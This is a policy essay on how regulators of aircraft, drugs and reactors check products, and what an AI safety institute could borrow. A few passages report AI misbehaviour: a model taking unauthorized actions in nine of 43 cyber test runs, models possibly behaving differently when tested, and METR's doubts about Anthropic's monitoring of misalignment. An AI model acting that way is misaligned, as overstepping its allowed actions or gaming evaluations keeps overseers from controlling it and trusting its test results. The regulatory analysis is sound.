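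Boeing first told the FAA that MCAS would act only in extreme high-speed maneuvers and would move the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing on the tail, by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The software could also act repeatedly, and it relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing didn't send the FAA certification documents that described the change, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. The FAA's flight test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers did not, and neither did the officials who set pilot training requirements. Those officials had agreed to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

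The FAA's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe should have prevented MCAS from depending on one sensor. But Boeing had classed an unwanted MCAS activation as less than catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and respond within about four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a 2012 simulator session and had called the result catastrophic.

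The FAA had left most of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing's ODA unit. Late in the project, FAA managers also let the unit approve the MCAS safety assessment, the *New York Times* reported in 2019. The FAA engineers best placed to question Boeing's assumptions therefore lacked a current description of MCAS and were not responsible for reviewing it.

On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, which crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way on March 10, 2019, killing 157. After the second crash, the FAA took full control of approving individual MAX jets, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets*.

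A review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities found in October 2019 that Boeing had given the FAA information about MCAS in fragments, so the FAA could not judge the system as a whole. It also found signs of undue pressure on members of Boeing's unit. In September 2020 the House Transportation Committee blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy as well as the FAA's weak oversight. It cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39 percent of the unit members who responded reported possible undue pressure. However, a committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation had concluded in January 2020 that delegation was effective and should continue.

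These findings are consistent because delegation had worked well for familiar parts, where the rules were settled and both sides knew what a failure would look like, but failed on new software whose danger depended on how pilots would react when surprised. Criminal law did little to make up for that failure. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines. A jury acquitted the more senior of the two pilots in 2022, and a judge dismissed the case against Boeing in November 2025.

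Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve the people a company chooses for its unit, and a manager who interferes with their work can face a civil penalty. Manufacturers must disclose systems that can act on the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate a finding about a critical design feature until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave. In 2024, an expert panel required by the law reported that Boeing had reorganized its unit, which reduced the opportunities for retaliation but did not eliminate them.

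In 2019 the FAA took away Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates, the final check on each finished MAX. It did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. Boeing kept its ODA throughout, and in May 2025 the FAA renewed it for three years. That September the FAA and Boeing began issuing certificates in alternating weeks, which the FAA said would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly. After eight months in which the two sets of checks produced comparable findings, the FAA (2026) let Boeing issue all the certificates again from July 20, 2026. The comparison was a sensible way to test a delegate, though Boeing knew about it and had good reason to be more careful than usual.

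The FAA has been more cautious about design. It certified the MAX-7, a smaller version of the airplane, in August 2026, after almost a decade of review. The FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors. It also required updates to the flight-control software and the cockpit alert system.

### What AI testers get to see

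Unlike these regulators, the AI institutes run many of the tests themselves but have no right to see the company's. An FDA reviewer seldom tests the drug but can read the results for every patient in the company's trials, while a UK AISI researcher may spend weeks testing a model without learning what the developer found in its own tests.

How much a tester can learn depends on their level of access to the model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, a tester can only send the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of what happens inside the model, such as the scores it gives to possible next words. White-box access gives the tester the weights, the training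 data and the development records.

Developers restrict access partly for good reasons. Hurel and colleagues list the risks of granting it, including theft of the model, accidental leaks and accounts that stay open after the work ends. Google supported their project. It covered private evaluators rather than governments, but a government laboratory could also lose a model's weights.

Testers can still get more access than the public does. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had given UK AISI versions of its models with some safeguards turned off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that, for tests of Claude Mythos 5 in the summer of 2026, the company disabled the cyber safeguards it puts on its general-release models, and UK AISI deliberately left internet access on. The model took unauthorized actions in nine of 43 runs.

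Removing the safeguards makes sense, because a test with them in place measures the filter and shows little about what a thief could do with the model. But testing the model without safeguards doesn't show how the developer trained it or uses it internally. A model may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its own assessment.

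### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has come closer than most outsiders to examining a developer's records the way a drug reviewer would. In early 2026 it ran a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it notes.

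In October METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, without the deeper access METR got later. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but redacted nothing.

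The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to the company's safeguards or alignment training. That support for a safety case may not last, because the next model will probably be more capable. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

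The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, possibly for security reasons. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the published report would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring, just as doctors who read only the journals were too confident in antidepressants.

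Anthropic has since expanded outside access, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". The announcement followed the company's own pledge in September and its signing of the White House accord, which calls for outside auditors. Anthropic also said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

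The first results came in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In an approval regime, the regulator would settle this disagreement, but METR could only publish its opinion.

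METR could not publish all of its reasons either. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still give its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Having to trust METR is better than having to trust Anthropic, but readers still cannot check the argument themselves.

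### Government testers, hired auditors or a clearinghouse

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, eight of them American, to work out who should examine advanced AI. It splits an audit into three jobs: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. Governments tend to do more of this work themselves when the risks are uncertain, a failure could hurt outsiders, the evidence is sensitive, and checking it is expensive. Public bodies do much of the work in aviation and in cybersecurity at nuclear plants. For new radio devices, private laboratories check that the rules are followed, and the government mostly supervises the laboratories.

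They therefore recommend that government staff or government-appointed experts run the most sensitive model tests, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access. Private firms could check a developer's management and most of its security, and run standard black-box benchmarks. The government would accredit these firms and set quality standards.

The paper's method is rough. It estimates how uncertain an industry's risks are partly by counting the pages in that industry's technical standards. It also states that it describes who audits now and did not measure which arrangements work best. Aviation scores high on public involvement, yet the FAA left much of the judging of the 737 MAX to Boeing. Still, the paper's reasoning is sound without the scores. Testing whether a model can help build a weapon requires secret knowledge of weapons and produces dangerous results, so a company competing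 for business is a poor choice for the job.

Government testers have security clearances and don't need the developer to hire them again, but the developer can currently end their access. Recent practice also partly contradicts the recommendation of Stein and colleagues, since the evaluator with employee-like access at Anthropic is a private nonprofit.

The draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, would have relied more on the company's own plan. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk. The draft defined this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The framework would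 cover security for model weights and internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. According to a document from Trahan's office, the draft would bring auditing standards and rules on transparency and whistleblowers to the federal level.

This kind of audit can show whether a company does what it says, which is useful, as METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring suggest. But an auditor who measures a company against its own framework cannot fail the framework for being too weak. The same sponsors' later FRONTIER Act would require the verifier to hold a license, but a verifier who wants the contract renewed would still have a reason to be lenient.

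The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse to fix that incentive. The clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards. Developers would pay fees to support the system, but the clearinghouse would choose which auditor examines which developer. The proposal compares this with the auditing of public companies' accounts, where an independent board oversees the auditors.

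An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports the idea. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues arranged for some factories to get a randomly assigned auditor instead. A central pool paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The randomly assigned auditors were 80 percent less likely than the ordinary ones to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so random assignment may not explain all of the improvement. Pollution is also much easier to measure than whether a model is dangerous.

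A larger problem with the clearinghouse is that developers can choose whether to pay into it, so one that expected a bad report could stay out. Mandatory participation would solve this, but a regulator would still need the power to refuse permission after a bad report. Without that, the clearinghouse's reports would be more honest but still only advisory.

### Borrowing the checks

AI regulators could adopt test registration soon. Before testing, a developer would tell the regulator which dangerous abilities it would test for, how it would do so, and what result would count as a pass. It would then report every run. Developers test their models constantly, so to avoid overwhelming the regulator with routine results, the rule should cover only the tests they rely on to justify release or internal use.

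AI tests are also easier to repeat than drug trials. The FDA can't repeat a trial on 3,000 patients, but a regulator with the model and the original test materials could rerun many of the developer's tests in a few days. Suppose that, after the developer submits its results, the regulator selects each test for a rerun with a probability of 10 percent. If the developer has faked 20 results, the regulator has an 88 percent chance of rerunning at least one of them. The regulator would need the same version of the model and the same tools, and would have to allow for some normal variation between runs.

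American law already makes it a crime to lie to the Commerce Department's AI institute, as to any other federal agency. But withholding information is generally a crime only when someone has a legal duty to disclose it, and no federal statute requires developers to tell the institute about a bad test result. A company can therefore legally show the institute its best evidence and leave out the rest. A duty to disclose would fix this with little added burden, and it would matter more than heavier penalties for lying.

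Delegation will be hard to avoid, because the people who understand a new model best work for its developer. The 2020 aviation law suggests that the regulator should keep whatever is new and depends on untested assumptions. Much of a frontier model fits that description, so an AI regulator could at first delegate little beyond standard benchmarks and routine security checks. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies in aviation and several other industries learned from continued access to information, wrote more standard guidance, and over time left more of the work to private auditors. An AI regulator could follow the same order. It could decide when an auditor is ready by having government and private testers examine the same model separately, similar to the FAA's alternating weeks.

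The redactions in METR's reports would do less damage under an approval regime, because the regulator would see what the public could not. METR saw much of Anthropic's file but had no power to withhold approval. The FDA can reject a drug, and it sees the company's whole file, including trade secrets that the law forbids its staff to reveal.

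## Advisory committees and public hearings

FDA reviewers can read a company's whole file, but the public mostly has to trust their judgment. When a drug is hard to evaluate, the agency can take the evidence to an advisory committee, a panel of outside experts who question the company and FDA staff in public and then hold a nonbinding vote. The NRC must consult a similar committee before licensing a power reactor, and outsiders can contest the license before a board of administrative judges. No outside panel votes in public on what CAISI or UK AISI has found about an AI model.

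### Inside an FDA meeting

The FDA has about 30 advisory committees, most of them for a particular field such as cancer drugs or vaccines. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the two that deal with opioid painkillers. According to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), each has 11 core voting members, one of whom represents consumers, and may have a non-voting member who represents industry. Members serve for up to four years. The FDA can add temporary members who know the disease or drug under discussion.

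Federal law generally bars members of FDA advisory committees from a meeting that could affect their own finances or those of a spouse or child. Before each meeting, members list any investments, grants and contracts related to the topic. If FDA staff find a conflict, they either exclude the member or grant a waiver because the interest is small or the agency needs the member's expertise. For 17 opioid meetings between June 2018 and May 2025, the FDA sent 496 invitations. Members withdrew or the agency excluded them 15 times, and it granted one waiver, to a member who owned stock in two competing firms. The cancer committee's members received 24 waivers over a similar period.

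GAO's main criticism is that nobody outside the FDA can check how it makes these decisions. The agency withdrew its guidance on financial conflicts in 2019 and still had no replacement in March 2026, although a law Congress passed more than 13 years earlier required such guidance.

Shortly before a meeting, the FDA publishes a briefing document from its own reviewers and usually another from the company. At the meeting, the reviewers and the company present their analyses and take questions. Members of the public then get at least an hour to speak, and patients often use it to describe life with the disease. Several speakers at the opioid meetings disclosed that the drug's maker had paid for their travel or asked them to speak. The committee members then discuss the FDA's questions and vote. They vote simultaneously so that nobody can copy the chair's vote, and then explain their votes aloud.

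### How often the FDA disagrees

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (2023) covers the 409 meetings that the FDA's drug committees held from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's action matched 262 of 298 votes (88 percent). It approved a new drug after 142 of 147 favorable votes (97 percent). It followed unfavorable votes much less often, approving the drug in 20 of 60 cases.

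An earlier study, *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019), seems to point the other way. It examined 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015, including those on medical devices, and found that the FDA departed from the committee's advice 22 percent of the time. In three-quarters of those cases, the FDA was stricter than the committee.

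The two studies probably differ partly because they checked outcomes at different times. *When FDA and advisory committees disagree*, a news article from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), reports that 48 of the 62 stricter decisions in the earlier study concerned new products, 29 of which the FDA later approved. The 2023 study followed drugs until as late as November 2022, so it would have counted many drugs that the FDA refused at first as approved.

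Neither study can show how often a committee changed the FDA's decision, because the agency and its advisers read the same data and would often agree anyway. The FDA also chooses most of the cases that committees review. By law, before approving a drug with a new active ingredient, it must either refer the drug to a committee or explain in writing why it did not. Public Citizen cites research showing that the FDA had referred 55 percent of the new drugs it approved in 2010 but 6 percent of those it approved in 2021.

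### Aducanumab

Biogen's drug aducanumab removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 the company stopped two identical large trials because an interim analysis predicted that both would fail. When more data came in, patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22 percent more slowly than those on a placebo, a difference of about 0.4 points on an 18-point scale. The other trial still showed no benefit.

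The FDA's committee on neurological drugs met in November 2020. FDA staff and Biogen had written its main briefing document together, though it included a critical analysis by an FDA statistician. The agency asked members whether it could reasonably treat the successful trial as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no and one was uncertain.

The Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee* describes the committee's vote on aducanumab as ten votes against approval, but the FDA had not asked the committee whether to approve the drug. In June 2021 the FDA approved it under an accelerated procedure, which requires only an effect that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The FDA relied on the drug's removal of amyloid. Its officials had told the committee that they were not using amyloid in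 that way, so the members had never voted on the FDA's eventual basis for approval.

Three members of the committee resigned. One of them, the Harvard professor Aaron Kesselheim, said the FDA's decision was probably the worst drug approval in recent American history. A congressional investigation later criticized the agency for working unusually closely with Biogen.

The committee failed to stop the approval, but its objections were public, so anyone deciding whether to use or pay for the drug could read them. Some large hospitals refused to give it to patients. In 2022 Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, limited coverage of this type of drug mostly to patients in clinical trials, and Biogen abandoned aducanumab in 2024. The AI Now Institute calls doctors and insurers a second line of defense when the FDA has not been rigorous enough, and considers the equivalent in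 AI immature. A committee's vote against an AI model would therefore have less effect unless large customers, cloud companies or insurers were ready to act on it.

### The FDA's retreat and return

The Trump administration's first FDA leaders saw little value in advisory committees. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug center, said the agency "would like to get away" from panels on individual drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. He thought the panels were redundant and a lot of work for everyone.

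The FDA held only seven advisory committee meetings in 2025, all before the autumn, and went against the committee's advice after three of them. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* takes this count from the investment bank Jefferies, which put the rate of disagreement for 2020 to 2024 at 16 percent. ("Adcomm" is industry shorthand for "advisory committee".) Seven meetings are too few to prove much, because even if the underlying rate had stayed at 16 percent, three or more disagreements would still happen by chance about 9 percent of the time.

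The FDA also tried "expert panels" on subjects such as hormone therapy for menopause. The speakers gave short presentations one after another and did not vote, and the agency did not screen them for conflicts of interest. *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements* (Craven, 2026) reports that Kesselheim and the lawyer C. Joseph Ross Daval think the FDA was choosing speakers whose opinions it already knew. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA) requires open meetings and published documents. A federal appeals court held in 1993 that it applies to people who give advice "as a group", and the panels seemed designed to avoid that description. Kesselheim is hardly neutral after aducanumab, but Genevieve Kanter, a health policy scholar who had no part in the article, also thought the panels were probably unlawful.

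The FDA began using advisory committees again at the end of April 2026. Commissioner Makary resigned in May, and his temporary successor, Kyle Diamantas, restored their routine use. Two meetings in July show what the committees can accomplish.

The first was about deramiocel, Capricor's treatment for heart disease in boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Capricor had announced in December that its main trial had succeeded. The FDA wrote in its briefing document that the trial had missed its goals, and the company's shares fell by about 70 percent over a weekend, according to Pharmaceutical Technology's *FDA AdCom shuns Capricor's DMD cell therapy amid data dispute*. Capricor disputed the FDA's account in front of the committee, which voted 9 to 3 against the drug. One member, the statistician Janet Wittes, called the results "very fragile", AJMC (2026) reports. The FDA rejected deramiocel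 in November and accused the company of serious violations of data integrity, according to Wu (2026), in *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*. Investors and patients had believed for seven months that the trial was a clear success, and they learned of the FDA's disagreement only because the agency had called a meeting.

The next day the same committee considered RP1, a melanoma treatment that the FDA had already rejected twice. Everyone in the trial had also received another cancer drug, so the FDA could not tell which drug had shrunk the tumors. It calculated a response rate of 15.7 percent, less than half the company's figure. The committee accepted many of the FDA's criticisms but voted 10 to 3 in favor, and the agency approved RP1 a week later. In *The FDA AdComm Reboot*, Rao (2026) thinks the committee and the patients who spoke changed the FDA's mind. That is plausible,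 but the FDA's leadership had also changed since the second rejection in April.

The quality of a committee's advice depends on its members. Also in July, another FDA panel voted 8 to 6 to let specialist pharmacies make certain peptides, which are popular with wellness influencers but have had little rigorous testing. BioCentury's *Peptides, RP1 advisory committees will test FDA's credibility* (2026) reports that seven of the panel's members had ties to peptide businesses. BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms, but to what end* reports that the committee that considered deramiocel and RP1 had only four standing members shortly before it met, and that the FDA could wait until two days before the meetings to name the rest.

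Diamantas has now resigned too, effective December 4, and Sara Brenner is taking over as acting commissioner (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). The FDA's use of committees has changed with each commissioner because the law leaves so much to the agency. According to RAPS's *FDA's adcomm process needs reform, researchers say*, Kesselheim and other researchers want Congress to require committee review for a minimum set of decisions, "a floor, not a ceiling".

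### The reactor safeguards committee

Congress set such a minimum for reactors in 1957, after the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had ignored its advisers and kept their advice from the public. In June 1956 the AEC's reactor safety committee reviewed a plan to build Fermi 1, an experimental type of reactor, near Detroit. The committee concluded that it had too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC issued a construction permit two months later anyway and withheld the committee's letter. Members of Congress were furious when they learned of it.

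The 1957 law made the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards permanent and required it to review every application to build or operate a power reactor. Its reports had to be public, except for classified material. In October 1966, a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant in Fermi 1 and some of the fuel melted, but nobody was hurt.

The committee has up to 15 members, mostly engineers and scientists, whom the NRC's commissioners appoint for four-year terms. The members read the company's application and the NRC staff's evaluation of it, question both sides, and send the commissioners a letter of advice. The commissioners can reject the advice but can no longer keep it secret. The NRC's staff normally reply to the letter in writing.

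Fresh reviewers can add to a staff review, as they did with NuScale's small reactor. NRC staff had been examining the design for three years when, in March 2020, the advisory committee drew attention to a problem with the emergency cooling. The reactor's water contains boron, which slows the chain reaction. In some accidents the water would boil and leave the boron behind, and when the steam condensed and flowed back, the diluted water could restart the reaction. NuScale changed the design so that the boron would mix better.

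In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reduce its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the minimum that the law requires and to focus the committee's reviews on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". The committee probably adds little by reviewing a standard design again. But it would be safer to let the committee decide which issues are novel, because the agency's managers could use that power to keep it away from questions they would rather not reopen.

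The FAA has no standing committee that reviews each new aircraft. It assembles experts for particular problems. For the 737 MAX, it assembled a board that included Air Force and NASA specialists to review Boeing's corrected software.

### Hearings before a licensing board

Reactor law also lets outsiders challenge an application directly. People who want a hearing must show that the reactor could affect them, which those who live within 50 miles of a proposed plant can generally do. They must also identify a specific error or gap in the application and support the claim with facts or expert opinion. An Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, usually made up of a lawyer and two technical experts, hears the evidence and rules on the dispute. Unlike an advisory committee's vote, its ruling stands unless the commissioners or a court overturns it.

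Objectors have to pay for their own lawyers and experts, and they seldom stop a reactor. In January 1984, however, a board refused an operating license for the Byron plant in Illinois because it had no confidence in the owner's checks on its contractors' work. The owner got the license that autumn, after further inspections and hearings.

The rule about who may object would work badly for AI, because a reactor mainly threatens people nearby, while a model on the internet could harm people anywhere. If the law let everyone object, the regulator could receive thousands of challenges to each release. If objectors had to show a particular threat to themselves, almost nobody would qualify. The requirement that objections be specific and supported would transfer better. A regulator could publish a summary of the developer's safety case and accept technical objections for a fixed period from anyone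 who met that standard. It could be required to answer each one in its decision.

### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 experts to advise the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. Members must be independent of every AI provider and publicly declare their interests.

Unlike an FDA committee, the panel can start a case itself. If it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" that sets out the facts and its reasons. The Commission may then demand documents, evaluate the model or use its other powers. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer on its behalf.

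This fixes a weakness of the American drug system, where the FDA can avoid an unfavorable vote by not holding a meeting. But the Act does not require the Commission to take action on an alert or to publish it. The Commission could therefore reject a warning without facing the public criticism that the FDA faced over aducanumab. The panel also has no set role before a launch, because the Commission doesn't approve models.

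### A committee for an AI institute

CAISI could have an advisory committee without a new law. The Federal Advisory Committee Act lets the head of an agency create one after consulting the General Services Administration and finding that the committee would be in the public interest. The FDA commissioner made a similar finding to extend the agency's cancer drug committee until September 2028, according to *Advisory Committee; Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee; Renewal* (2026). British ministers can also appoint expert committees without legislation, and have long had one on toxic chemicals.

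Only a new law could give CAISSI's committee the evidence it needs and a decision to advise on. FDA committees can examine a company's trials because the law makes the company submit them, while CAISSI's committee would see only what a developer agreed to share. Without one, the committee could still vote on a useful question, such as whether the tests support a developer's claim that its model would not help a novice make a biological weapon. If it voted no, the developer would have to choose between delaying the model and releasing it despite a public warning. The developer might also stop sharing its models. A later Commerce Secretary could also let the committee lapse, which the NRC cannot do with its own.

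Finding members would be harder than in medicine. Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the developers, own shares in them, or depend on them for grants and computing power. The institute would have to exclude anyone with a stake in the developer under review or in a direct competitor, and grant a few public waivers for lesser ties. It could fill many seats with microbiologists, security engineers and statisticians who have never worked in AI. Wittes could judge whether a trial result was fragile without being a specialist in muscular dystrophy. But a panel with no one who had trained a large model could miss ways a developer's tests might mislead.

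Some of the evidence is also secret. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the classified standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes independent assessments by federally funded research centers such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and take no money from developers. However, these centers work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the government.

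Federal law already lets a committee close the parts of a meeting that deal with classified information or trade secrets. The reactor committee's public letter, with the classified details removed, is a sensible model for the rest. An AI committee could publish its questions, its members' names and interests, each vote with the reasons for it, and the institute's reply. It could withhold working attack methods and the details of a developer's training. Where it had to withhold evidence, it could describe the kind of evidence and how much its conclusion depended on that evidence, much as METR did in its report on Anthropic.

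Speed is also a difficulty. The FDA usually has months to prepare a meeting, while Executive Order 14409 gives the government at most 30 days with a model. A standing committee could spend most of its time on the institute's test methods and thresholds, which apply to many models. It could then meet at short notice on the few releases where its members saw a serious dispute.

An advisory committee would be worth creating now if the AI safety institute agreed in advance to publish the votes and the reasons. Without that agreement, the institute could cite its experts when they supported it and say nothing when they did not, as the US Atomic Energy Commission did with the Fermi 1 reactor. An institute that would not agree to publish would do better to consult experts individually and not present their advice as an independent review.

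## Refusal, deadlines and appeal

An advisory committee can recommend against a product, but only the regulator can refuse it. Drug, aircraft and nuclear regulators rarely refuse anything permanently. They usually tell the company what is missing and wait for a response. The company has a strong reason to respond because it can't sell or operate the product in the meantime. An AI safety institute could also tell a developer what is missing today, but the developer could release its model without responding.

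### How regulators say no

When the FDA decides it can't approve a drug as submitted, it sends the company a "complete response letter". The letter lists the deficiencies, such as a failed trial, an unexplained side effect or a factory that didn't pass inspection, and usually recommends ways to fix them. The company can resubmit the application, withdraw it or ask for a formal hearing, though few ask for a hearing.

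Leonard Sacks and other FDA staff followed 302 drugs with new active ingredients that companies first submitted between 2000 and 2012. The agency approved half of them on the first attempt. It later approved 71 of the 151 it had turned down, after a median delay of 435 days.

For years the public learned of these letters mostly from the companies. In 2015 Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared 61 letters with the companies' announcements. The companies had announced nothing about 11 of the letters, and 13 of the announcements gave none of the FDA's reasons. The FDA began publishing the letters in 2025. An AI regulator should publish its own from the start, after removing anything that would help an attacker.

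The NRC sometimes denies an application outright. In March 2020 the start-up Oklo applied to build and run a new type of small reactor in Idaho. The NRC wanted more information about the worst accident the plant might suffer and about which parts were essential to safety. In January 2022 it denied the application because Oklo hadn't supplied enough, though the company was free to apply again. The NRC couldn't tell whether the reactor was safe, which is enough for a denial when the applicant bears the burden of proof.

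Withdrawal is far more common than refusal. Power companies filed 18 applications for combined licenses between 2007 and 2009. The NRC granted eight, and the companies suspended or withdrew the other ten, largely because natural gas had become cheap and demand for electricity had stalled. A licensing board had already ruled one of the ten, Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, ineligible because a French company owned it.

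The FAA seldom issues a refusal. It withholds the certificate, or permission for the next stage of testing, until the company has dealt with every open item. In May 2021 the agency told Boeing that its new 777X was not ready for official flight tests. It cited missing data and a December 2020 test flight in which the airplane had pitched without a command from the pilots. The FAA didn't let those tests begin until July 2024.

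Regulators can also attach conditions to an approval. The FDA can approve a drug for fewer uses than the company wanted, require a warning on the label or demand further studies, although companies often don't finish them. Conditions would suit AI well. A regulator could let a developer offer a model through its own servers but not publish the weights, or allow only vetted security teams to use the model's strongest hacking abilities. Several American proposals from 2026 include few options between release and a ban.

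### Thalidomide and the 60-day clock

Under the 1938 drug law, a company could start selling a new drug if the FDA didn't object within 60 days. The agency could extend the deadline to 180 days by writing to the company, and it could refuse the drug only after offering a hearing.

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany and Britain. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier. As a graduate student in 1937, she had helped with the animal tests that identified the poisonous ingredient in Elixir Sulfanilamide.

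Kelsey and her colleagues thought the evidence was thin. Many of the clinical reports read like testimonials. Thalidomide made people sleepy but not animals, so animals might not absorb it the same way, and the animal tests might be a poor guide to its safety. Shortly before the 60 days ran out, Kelsey wrote to Merrell that its application was incomplete. The 60 days started again when the company sent more data.

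She did this repeatedly. In February 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage after taking thalidomide for months. She asked Merrell about it and later requested evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy, which the company didn't have. Merrell contacted her or her superiors about 50 times to press for approval.

In November 1961 a German pediatrician, Widukind Lenz, linked thalidomide to babies born with missing or shortened limbs, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug in West Germany. Merrell withdrew its American application the following March. Thalidomide had injured more than 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA counted 17 in the United States. Merrell had given the drug to more than 1,000 doctors there for what it called research.

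Even the full 180 days would have run out in March 1961, eight months before Lenz's warning. Kelsey kept the drug off the market by insisting that the application was incomplete, and a less stubborn reviewer might have let the deadline pass.

The 1962 amendments reversed the default, so a drug now stays off the market unless the agency approves it. Kelsey's method of rejecting applications as incomplete survives as a more orderly procedure, in which the FDA has 60 days to decide whether an application is complete enough to review. In February 2026 it refused to accept Moderna's application for a flu vaccine, objecting to the vaccine the company had used for comparison. It changed its mind about a week later, after meeting the company.

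### Deadlines without automatic approval

The FDA sets its working deadlines in agreements with the drug industry, which pays fees toward the reviews. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the agency aims to decide within ten months of the end of that 60-day check, or within six months if the drug would be a significant advance against a serious disease. The FDA tries to meet these targets for 90 percent of applications and can add three months if the company sends major new data during the review.

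A company can't start selling a drug just because the FDA misses a deadline. It can sue, since the drug law separately gives the agency 180 days to approve an application or offer a hearing, but a court will only order the agency to decide. In 2018 Vanda Pharmaceuticals asked the FDA to approve its sleep drug Hetlioz for jet lag. The agency declined in 2019, and Vanda requested a hearing. In January 2024 a federal judge ruled that the FDA had missed the legal deadline and ordered it to act. The FDA then denied the hearing and refused the application. In August 2025 an appeals court held that the agency had been wrong to dismiss Vanda's evidence without a hearing and sent the case back, which left Vanda still unable to market the drug for jet lag nearly seven years after applying.

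The NRC has traditionally published a schedule for each review, and reviews of new designs have often taken several years. A 2024 law gives the agency 25 months to decide on certain reactors that reuse an approved design at an existing nuclear site. President Trump's May 2025 order, which also cut back the reactor safeguards committee, called for an 18-month limit on decisions about building and operating new reactors. If the NRC misses a deadline, the company still has no license.

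The FAA has no comparable deadline for certifying a design. The five-year limit on an airliner application applies to the manufacturer, which may have to meet newer safety rules if it takes longer.

A company that gets a final refusal from any of these agencies has 60 days to challenge it in a federal appeals court. The judges decide whether the agency followed the law and had enough evidence, but don't retest the product. For drugs, the statute makes the FDA's factual findings conclusive if substantial evidence supports them.

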